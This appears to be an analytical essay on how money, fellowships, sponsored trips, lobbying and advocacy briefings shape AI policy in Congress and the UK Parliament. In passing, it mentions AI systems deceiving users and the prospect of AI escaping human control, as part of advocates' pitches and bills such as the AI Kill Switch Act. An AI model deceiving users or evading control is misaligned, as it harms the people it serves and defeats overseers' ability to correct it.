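In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of a committee that had just put forward plans to license AI, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

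Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It gave the Horizon Institute its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner, and Good Ventures, another of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's organizations, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy donors.

Many of the people Politico interviewed called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO later made the same charge against Horizon, saying the AI industry was putting its own people into Congress, where they might write the laws that govern it. The charge depends on what the donors stand to gain. Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic but transferred his stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents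 show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The stake was by then reportedly worth about $500 million. He can no longer profit from it personally, though the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

The donors also have an interest in the policy itself, because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want Congress to act on that. The House rule against giving a fellow work that benefits the sponsor fits a drug company much better than a foundation, whose benefit would be the passage of a law it believes in. If that counted as a benefit under the rule, a fellow paid by an environmental group could not work on pollution.

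Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls on chips, and some have published essays attacking the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is decent evidence that fellows aren't held to one position, but a program can lean one way without screening applicants, because people who already worry about AI risk are more likely to apply. The critics' best evidence is that fellows worked on subjects the donors care about. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department. But critics have not identified a provision that a fellow wrote to please a donor.

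Both Fortune and the Examiner say the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 permits these arrangements. That law mainly covers experts on loan to agencies, while House offices rely on the exception for educational fellowships. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, cited the act to defend his appointment. He said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had hired AI experts in the same way.

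The critics Politico cited also feared that talk of long-term risks would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms." That could happen, since a committee chair can hold only so many hearings, but nobody has pointed to a hearing or bill on present harms that was displaced by one on catastrophe. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which worried them more to begin with. This is evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that hearing about catastrophe makes people worry less about present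 harms. It doesn't settle what happens in Congress, because legislators have less time to spare than survey respondents.

Another complaint is that rules against AI risk would benefit the leading firms. A license or an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a big developer may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further and argues that big business doesn't need to capture the regulations because it created them. Some advocates of regulation make the opposite complaint, including Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

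These complaints can't both be true of the same company and the same rule, and which one applies depends on whom the rule covers. The Great American AI Act, the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require safety audits twice a year, but only of large developers, so small rivals wouldn't have to pay for them. It would also stop states from passing new AI regulations for three years, which much of the industry has lobbied for. The limit on states is much better evidence that the leading firms got their way than the audit requirement is.

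### Fellows backed by AI companies

The conflict is clearer when the donors sell AI. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of AI fellows whom AAAS, the scientific society, had placed in Congress (*Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft*). Almost any serious AI bill would affect at least one of those companies, so a fellow would have to avoid most AI policy to avoid work that benefits the sponsors.

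The defense is that AAAS runs the program and the offices assign the work, which separates the companies from the fellows as House rules require. Having five sponsors probably helps too, because their interests differ. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad, for example, while a rule that gave American buyers priority could help Microsoft. But all five have reason to prefer light rules on liability, and AAAS has reason to keep them happy if it wants to run the program again.

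Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks fellowships with industry or private money do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. He also asked Transformer why Congress relies on the technology industry for brain power "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress could afford to do so, since the $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023 would pay about 90 people for a year at Horizon's standard rate of $130,000, before benefits.

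### The trip to Austin

At the end of May 2026, a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with technology companies. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, paid for the trip. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that want Congress to override state AI laws.

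The guests were well chosen, because they review the text of bills and advise members on how to vote. They included senior lawyers from the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force.

Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The trade association's chief executive, Jason Oxman, soon praised it, while J.B. Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen said it strips states of the power to respond to real harms. The trip can hardly have produced the draft, because nobody writes and negotiates 269 pages in four days. It may have had more influence afterward, because the committee lawyers who had spent three days with one side of the argument would help decide which amendments to accept.

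House rules allow private sponsors to pay for travel connected with an aide's official duties. The aide must first get approval from the employing member and the Ethics Committee, and must file a public report within 15 days of returning. A sponsor that employs lobbyists can generally pay only for a one-day event, while one without lobbyists can pay for up to four days in the United States. Lobbyists may not travel with the aide.

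The trade association had 45 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, according to *Generative Influence*, a study for Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). If it had paid for the trip itself, the aides could have stayed for about a day. A separate institute can pay for three days, provided it has no lobbyists of its own. The rule restricts who pays for the flight and hotel much more than it restricts whom the aides meet.

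Congressional aides often take sponsored trips. Moore (2025), in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, used travel disclosures to show that aides' sponsored trips during the August 2025 recess included conferences and tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. An aide who has never seen a data center or met an AI engineer can learn a lot this way, but one who hears only from companies won't know which of their claims other experts dispute.

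### Courses for congressional staff

The House gives universities easier terms than trade associations, exempting them from the one-day limit even if they employ lobbyists. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI hosts an annual boot camp on AI for congressional staff (Stanford HAI, 2026). The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that Google and Microsoft back the institute and that its co-director, Fei-Fei Li, used to work at Google. These ties are a reason to look at the list of speakers, but they don't show that either company influenced the teaching. Unlike a trade association, Stanford also has a reputation to protect among other scientists.

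The Foundation for American Innovation, which runs the course for conservatives described earlier, also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers. Transformer reports that its members attend dinners and expert sessions and travel to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Like Horizon, the foundation has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* records $423,500 for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". The grant followed support in 2023 and was meant to be the last.

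The foundation's latest list of topics suggests that its course doesn't cover AI risk in much depth, though it probably would if donors controlled what such groups teach. Donors' influence may have ended with the grant, or they may never have had much.

The R Street Institute is more open about its slant than most sponsors. It tells applicants that they will study AI policy through a "market-oriented lens", so aides can allow for the bias. The sessions are off the record, and because the course is held in Washington, it produces no travel disclosure. The public therefore knows less about these six weeks of classes than about a three-day trip to Austin.

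None of these sponsors has published a study of whether its trip or course changed what aides know or what their offices do. When a course has more qualified applicants than places, the sponsor could easily run one by choosing among them at random, then giving those admitted and those turned away the same exam on AI a few months later.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds up the reports of 11 large technology companies and trade associations. These 11 organizations spent $41.8 million from January to June 2026, 10% more than in the same months of 2025. In the second quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Google's parent Alphabet spent $5.3 million, and Microsoft spent about $3 million. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia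 $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. None of these three had federal lobbyists four years earlier.

Little changed at the top in the third quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Spending by the newer companies is growing much faster. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO also reports a 23% rise from the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups must count differently, so growth can't be measured by comparing one group's figures with the other's.

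Nobody can say how much of this money was for AI, because lobbyists don't have to divide their spending by subject. On the disclosure form, they choose from a list of broad subjects such as taxes, trade and defense. AI is not on the list, though they can mention it in a free-text box. Meta's reports for late 2025 covered children's safety online and chip exports as well as AI regulation, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

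Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the best-known estimate of spending on AI lobbying, almost $130 million in 2025. Its reporters added up what lobbying firms earned from clients whose lobbying reports mentioned AI or a related term. This overcounts because a report that mentions AI once among ten subjects counts in full, and because the search terms include "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". The total also omits spending on companies' own lobbyists and on advisers who don't have to register. The defense company TurbineOne pays a lobbying firm for help with its AI messaging, and those fees appear in no disclosure.

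The $130 million also includes spending by groups on opposite sides. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, spent more than $1 million. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

Counting lobbyists avoids having to divide spending between AI and other issues. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Most of them work for companies outside the technology industry, such as hospitals, banks and retailers. This is strong evidence that AI now concerns nearly every industry, but it is little evidence about lobbying on AI risk, because a hospital association that asks how Medicare will pay for diagnostic software counts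 the same as a developer that opposes safety audits.

Much of this lobbying spending would exist without AI. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic is the easiest to attribute to AI, since AI is all they sell. But they also lobby on data centers and government contracts, and together they spent only about $6 million in 2025, compared with Meta's $26 million.

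### What safety advocates spend

Groups that want Congress to act on AI risk have far fewer lobbyists than companies and their trade groups. Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client and found that companies and trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings on AI in 2025. The other 18% included unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, so AI safety groups must account for much less than 18%.

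Their budgets are harder to compare, because most of them publish research or train people as well as lobby. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on the risks of frontier AI, is typical. It started in 2023 with money from Rethink Priorities, a research group that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Open Philanthropy's *AI funding for individuals work and study support* lists a further $2.9 million for the institute's salaries and running costs. Meta spends that much on lobbying in about a month and a half. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another new group in Semafor's article, relied at first on the savings of one founder, Eric Gastfriend.

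Tax law widens the gap, because it limits the share of their budgets that charities can spend on lobbying but sets no limit for companies. Under the test that many charities choose, even the largest can spend at most $1 million a year. Charities can set up a separate organization that lobbies more, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible.

Lobbying totals understate how much money the safety side has. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, nearly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025. Horizon would object to being counted on any side, and a fellow who works for a senator is not a lobbyist, but philanthropists pay for much of the AI expertise inside congressional offices.

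Both are small compared with election money. AI developers, their executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than four times what the 11 organizations in Issue One's analysis spent on lobbying in half a year. The donors don't all want the same laws. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have been among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules.

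### Whether money buys access

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran the first randomized experiment on whether donors get better access to Congress, published as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the organization randomly chose whether to describe them to each office as local donors or only as local constituents.

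The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to meet the group in 12.5% of the offices that knew its members were donors, and in 2.4% of the others. When other senior aides are counted too, the group met a senior person three to four times as often in the offices that knew. Since the people and the request were otherwise the same, the mention of donations must have made the difference.

The member or chief of staff took a meeting in only about a dozen offices, so the true ratio between the percentages could be much higher or lower. The experiment also involved only one organization and had nothing to do with AI. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, and a company with a large political fund presumably gets meetings more easily than a few local donors do.

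The experiment didn't measure whether anyone who met a donor then supported a bill they would otherwise have opposed. A chief of staff may see donors out of politeness, or to keep them giving, and then do what the office had already planned.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes addressed the question of influence more directly in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). In 2016 they surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and about 100 replied, roughly one in ten of those invited. They asked the aides how many of their constituents supported each of five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. They then compared the answers with estimates of opinion in each state or district from a large national survey. Aides often guessed wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups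 made larger errors.

An experiment within the survey offers some evidence about cause. The researchers asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and varied who had sent them. Aides were more likely to treat the letters as representative of the district when the writers were employees of a large company than when they were ordinary constituents. Business contacts may well distort what aides believe about voters, though hypothetical letters are a weak test of this.

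About 45% of the aides in the survey said they had changed their minds about legislation after dealing with a group that had given to their member's campaign. This doesn't show that the donation was the reason. Groups that donate also tend to employ well-informed lobbyists, whose arguments might have convinced the aides without a donation. An aide can also change his mind without changing the member's vote. To separate the effect of the donation from that of the argument, a study would have to give every office the same briefing and vary only whether the group was a donor.

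Judging by Kalla and Broockman's study, people who want to talk to Congress about AI risk and have no record of donations can expect to meet a junior aide. That may be less of a disadvantage than it sounds, because the junior aide usually writes the memo.

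## Meetings in which advocates brief lawmakers on AI risk

People with no record of donations can often get half an hour with a congressional aide by emailing to ask. Since 2023, advocates worried about AI risk have held hundreds of these meetings, and some have written about them in detail. Akash Wasil met congressional staff in 2023, when he worked with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The Center for AI Policy, a separate organization, lobbied Congress for binding safety rules from June 2023 until it closed in 2025. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), began briefing British politicians in late 2024 and American ones in mid-2025.

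### Getting a meeting

Wasil had hardly worked in policy before he went to Washington. In Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written dialogue, he recalls first consulting 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most of them had never spoken to congressional staff about AI risk, and one fairly prominent person told him not to do it. He then sent a short email to the aides who covered technology policy, saying where he worked and that he was writing a response to a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. In May and June he had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. He doubts he could have had as many on another subject. GPT-4 had come out in March, and aides with many other priorities wanted someone to explain what a large language model was.

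ControlAI had no contacts in the UK Parliament when it started. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work there, first looked for politicians interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to people cold. Her paper *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* recommends following up relentlessly, because busy politicians answer whatever is at the top of their inbox. Nobody got angry with her for following up, and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask whether a colleague might also be interested.

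The Center for AI Policy also held panels for congressional staff on subjects they already followed, such as AI and music or AI and education, mainly to find aides who hadn't heard of the center. In February 2025 it brought student teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks. Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour.

In Washington, advocates usually meet with an aide instead of the lawmaker. Wasil mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, the junior aides who answer constituents' mail, along with a few legislative directors. Aides introduced him to two members of Congress. In the UK, García Martínez usually met the politician. Members of the House of Commons have only three to five staff, many of whom mainly help constituents, and some members of the House of Lords have none, so politicians often have no aide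 who could take the meeting for them.

### What happens in the meeting

The Center for AI Policy's meetings lasted 30 minutes, and ControlAI's British briefings last 45. Wasil held his in congressional offices or by video call. He began by asking whether the aide had questions about AI, but the aide usually wanted him to go first. He introduced the Center for AI Safety, said he was working on global security risks from advanced AI, described a few ideas for regulation and then stopped for questions. Some aides asked about extinction, and others about deepfakes or how Congress could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

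ControlAI's briefings are more of a pitch. García Martínez opens with a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which leading AI scientists and company executives said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". If she opened by claiming that AI could cause human extinction, the politician would ask why, and she doesn't have the standing to make the case alone. She hands over the list of signatories and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and the politician reads down the page to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She explains what worries the signatories only after that.

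Some politicians suspect that AI executives who warn of danger are hyping their products to attract investors. One advocate answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public. One politician told her that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, and a staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Many people assume that if an AI system deceives its users, an engineer must have programmed it to. Her stock reply is that AI is "grown, not built", a phrase that a politician can remember and repeat to a constituent.

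A good briefing also has to include a request. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that one politician stopped her halfway through and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She says she has since tried to bring up the next step much earlier. In the UK, the main request is to sign ControlAI's campaign statement. Congressional aides often asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, but he had none.

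Advocates usually leave documents behind. García Martínez brings recent press articles, and politicians tend to ask if they can keep them. Alon Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* contains a four-page handout for congressional offices with the 2023 statement, polls, incidents of AI misbehavior and a policy proposal. It also includes a one-page card of reminders that Torres wrote for himself. Wasil started bringing a one-page summary halfway through his trip and wished he had done so sooner. Afterward he sent everyone his finished response to the federal agency, which was more than 20 pages long, and he now thinks it should have been much shorter.

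Advocates can't easily tell from the conversation whether a meeting went well, because, as Wasil points out, aides are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them they wasted everyone's time. He and García Martínez both judge meetings by what people do next. A few aides sent Wasil drafts their offices were working on, introduced him to colleagues or asked for help with a proposal. He thinks this minority accounted for most of the trip's value. About 10% of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or taking a leading part in someone else's. By the end he knew of about four aides, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill.

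Four allies is a modest result from 50 to 70 meetings, but finding them among thousands of aides would be very useful to someone with a bill to promote. The result also fits the theory of lobbying as a legislative subsidy, because Wasil mostly learned from the meetings whom to help. Most of the aides he met were open to the idea that AI could be catastrophic, and some already worried about it, but they were glad that somebody else was working on the problem.

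### The Center for AI Policy and its model bill

Unlike Wasil, the Center for AI Policy could offer lawmakers a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described in 2025 as its most important document. The bill would require private audits of the most advanced AI models and set up a small federal office that could block a model's release if it found the audit inadequate. It would also make companies liable for catastrophic harm, track large purchases of AI chips and let the government act at once if an AI system was escaping human control. The center published the bill in April 2024. A year later, it revised the bill to rely more on private auditors and less on government officials, in order to appeal to Republicans.

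Green-Lowe says the center held 406 congressional meetings in just under two years and met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings would cover between 50 and 60 people, so if both figures are right, the group was small compared with Congress, which has 535 voting members, each with an office. Meeting the same few dozen aides repeatedly may well be the better strategy, since Wasil thought aides with so many priorities needed to hear about the subject more than once.

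Aides often asked Green-Lowe what other groups thought of his proposals, because most offices want to back a bill that can pass. Advocates who haven't talked to the industry, the unions or their own allies can't answer that question. Aides also knew less than he expected. In a post that García Martínez quotes from the same series, he recalls that in December 2024 at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

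The center's best evidence of influence is that three offices accepted its edits to their AI bills. Green-Lowe gives examples of the kinds of edits, such as stronger powers for a safety office and financial independence for its officials. He didn't name the offices because that would have broken Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed. Some of the center's other work is public. Three offices quoted its support in press releases, and it was the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million bill to help companies that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers are.

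Green-Lowe wrote this account as an appeal for donations, warning that the center would have to close within 30 days without more money. It didn't get the money. Former staff blame both the center and its funders. They say the center hired too fast and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that two founding members left early after disagreements over direction. They also say some funders preferred research, or feared that clumsy advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue. Former staff don't know whether the center had an impact.

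Green-Lowe had a reasonable argument that the meetings mattered even if no bill passed. He thought Congress had panicked about AI in spring 2023 and found that safety advocates had neither a concrete proposal nor political contacts, so he wanted to have both ready before Congress next became alarmed. But contacts are useful only while someone maintains them, and the center had been gone for about a year when House leaders received the bipartisan letter about "warning shots" in September 2026.

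### What ControlAI's British figures count

ControlAI has published more numbers on its briefings than anyone else. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings in the UK, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. Of the sample, 42% were members of the House of Commons, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. In December 2025, California Insider reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the campaign statement, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defense secretary.

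About 48.5% of the politicians who attended a meeting and weren't already supporters signed afterwards, according to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. The rate fairly excludes politicians who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting began, because the briefing didn't persuade them. But it also excludes everyone who declined or ignored the invitation, so it is much higher than the chance that a randomly chosen politician would sign. The campaign had 125 signatories on May 5, 2026, fewer than one in ten UK parliamentarians.

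At least 45 or so of those signatures can't have come from meetings. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then, including some with staff and some with people it had met before. Even if each had been a first meeting with one politician who hadn't signed, a rate of 48.5% would produce only about 80 signatures. More than 10,000 emails from constituents brought in perhaps five to ten of those 45. If so many politicians signed without a briefing, some of those who signed after one would probably have done so anyway, which would make the true effect of a meeting smaller than 48.5 percentage points.

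In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the politicians she met had signed, so the rate rose a good deal in a year. Her pitch may have improved with practice. She says the first ten signatures were the hardest, growth was steady up to 40 or 50, and supporters then began introducing their colleagues. By then a politician could see dozens of respectable names on the list, so signing was much less risky. She also mentions outside causes, including public anger over sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. ControlAI has no comparison group of similar politicians it didn't invite, so nobody can separate the effect of the briefings from the effect of these other causes.

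Lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest at gaining support. It gained about 94 signatories a year with roughly three people working on Parliament, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 a year. But both authors have a conflict of interest, which they disclose. They belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. The comparison is also rough, because it is easier for a politician to sign a general statement than to publicly support a particular bill, as Zero Hour asks.

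The campaign has had some results beyond signatures. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven members cosponsored it, but the Commons hadn't considered it by early May. In Canada, where one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers, Parliament held a series of hearings at which the group's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), testified.

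None of this is law, and signatures alone seldom produce a law. In one comparison campaign, Friends of the Earth got 412 members of Parliament to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began. But Friends of the Earth also had about 200,000 people writing to their representatives and a coalition of more than 100 organizations. The UK government controls most of what Parliament passes, and ControlAI has hardly reached ministers. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

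### ControlAI in Washington

ControlAI's American campaign is newer than its UK one and has mostly reached staff rather than lawmakers. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices. Members took part at no more than about a fifth of those offices, whereas in the UK nine out of ten first briefings were with a parliamentarian. ControlAI's request to Congress, a global prohibition on developing superintelligence, is also bigger than its request in the UK. It refuses to back measures that it thinks don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on new data centers. ControlAI also says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials.

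ControlAI has published no count of American signatures and no equivalent of the 48.5% rate. An aide can't sign a statement for a lawmaker, so there may be few signatures to count. The clearest public result is a connection to the AI Kill Switch Act. When Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026, Lieu's press release quoted Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, who called it "a great step in the right direction". ControlAI also wrote the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that gives constituents a script for phoning their representatives.

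An endorsement in a press release is not evidence that ControlAI's briefings led to the bill. Lieu didn't need persuading. According to lgonza and the co-author, when ControlAI started its British campaign in 2024, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI may still have helped him find supporters for the bill.

### How directly to speak of extinction

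Advocates disagree about whether to tell lawmakers plainly that AI could cause human extinction, and about whether to ask for a ban on superintelligence. An advocate can do one without the other, as the Center for AI Policy did when it spoke openly about catastrophic risk but asked for audits. Green-Lowe reported that when his team raised a ban or a pause on superintelligence research with aides, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". He said that when the team talked about mandatory audits, aides were interested, invited them back to meet more senior staff and asked for comments on bills.

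He wrote that a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people more than audits if countries could enact and enforce one, but he saw nothing his group could do to bring it about. He also argued that the smaller measures would make a pause possible later. The government had no list of the country's data centers and too few experts to say which models counted as advanced, so after deciding on a moratorium, it would need months to prepare before it could order any company to stop.

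ControlAI argues that superintelligence can't be developed safely, so the only protection is for nobody to build it. If that is right, an advocate who asks only for audits gives the lawmaker a false idea of what would solve the problem. García Martínez adds that politicians compare what advocates tell them, so someone who softens the message for one party and sharpens it for another will lose the trust of both. She expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently, but found that party mattered less than background, such as whether they had studied computer science or worked on related legislation.

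Staff and politicians who saw the campaign statement early on also advised her against the word "extinction", saying nobody would sign. She kept the word, and more than 100 people signed. She now asks how many people a piece of advice comes from, and requires much more evidence to change a core message than a minor one. This approach served her well here, but it would also lead a campaigner with a bad message to keep using it for a long time.

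Her success shows that the advice was wrong about the word, at least in Britain, but not that Green-Lowe was wrong about a ban, because the statement doesn't mention one. The statement says that scientists and executives have called for the world to reduce the risk of extinction, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should introduce the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful systems. A politician can sign it without personally estimating the risk of extinction, and a Labour member who signs is asking the government to keep its promise.

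ControlAI's policy proposals went further. In comments on the LessWrong version of her first post, García Martínez (leticiagarcia, 2025) described a licensing system for advanced AI and a regulator with the power to prohibit superintelligence. She talked to politicians more directly about prohibition as they learned more, and by December 2025 some members of Parliament were calling for it in debates. So the British campaign started with a blunt warning and a moderate request, then made the larger request to people who had already agreed to the first.

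Several differences between the campaigns probably matter more than their choice of words. An American aide who hears about a pause has to imagine defending it to a boss who will ask about China, while British politicians have less reason to think their country is about to win or lose the race. Green-Lowe thought a pause would win support more easily if there were very credible evidence that the UK, the EU and China would join. García Martínez also usually spoke to people who could decide on the spot, whereas an aide can at most write a favorable memo. A memo that recommends banning a technology the leadership wants to promote could embarrass its author.

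The date may matter most. Green-Lowe was describing 2023 to early 2025, when, he said, any binding rule for American developers was at the edge of what Congress would discuss. He guessed that a moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War to become a serious option. Congress has since become more willing to talk about it. At a House roundtable in April 2026, described in an article posted by Rep. Min's office, Rep. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, worried that AI would outpace lawmakers with potentially disastrous consequences, while Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. In September Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Rep.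 Greg Casar proposed legislation for one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An aide who hears the idea today is much more likely to have heard it before.

Wasil has also become franker about loss of control. In 2023 he listed it among other dangers and seldom dwelt on it, and he later said he would emphasize it more if he did the meetings again. By 2025, he wrote in a comment to leticiagarcia, he was meeting more policymakers who understood that AI was risky but didn't know what to do about it. He had come to think explaining loss of control was more important than convincing people that AI has big risks, because loss of control distinguishes AI from other dangerous technologies.

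There is fairly good evidence that an advocate can mention extinction without ending the meeting, especially if they can point to the experts' statement. There is much less evidence on whether to ask for a ban. ControlAI has asked for one at scores of congressional offices but hasn't reported how those meetings ended or how many aides agreed to meet again. It has also found that it can support a smaller measure without giving up on the ban, since its script for the AI Kill Switch Act asks representatives only to cosponsor that bill. The Center for AI Policy did much the same when it endorsed about a dozen modest bills while promoting its own.

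### The committee chairs

A reader who had tried to do AI policy work in Washington in 2018 sharply criticized Wasil's account for never mentioning committees or their chairs. In the reader's view, a fifth of the members of Congress hold more than 80% of the power, and the members in the bottom half are the easiest to meet. The reader said these members' aides talk to as many people as possible and make them feel heard, partly to hide how little influence the office has. An advocate could therefore spend two months in pleasant meetings without influencing any legislation.

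The percentages are a guess, and the reader was too cynical about what aides do. But the basic point is right, because a committee chair can kill a bill by never scheduling it. Green-Lowe conceded part of the point, writing that even the most unwelcome group can get a meeting or two with a junior aide because offices find it easier to humor people than to offend them. Getting a meeting is therefore weak evidence of influence, and an office's willingness to meet may partly reflect how little it has to do with AI legislation.

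Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important, especially for someone promoting a particular bill. He recommended winning over the chair if possible and finding at least one committee member who would make the bill a priority, because many bills die only because nobody on the committee pushed for them. This is harder for AI bills because there is no AI committee, but he thought an advocate could usually narrow the likely committees to one to three in each chamber.

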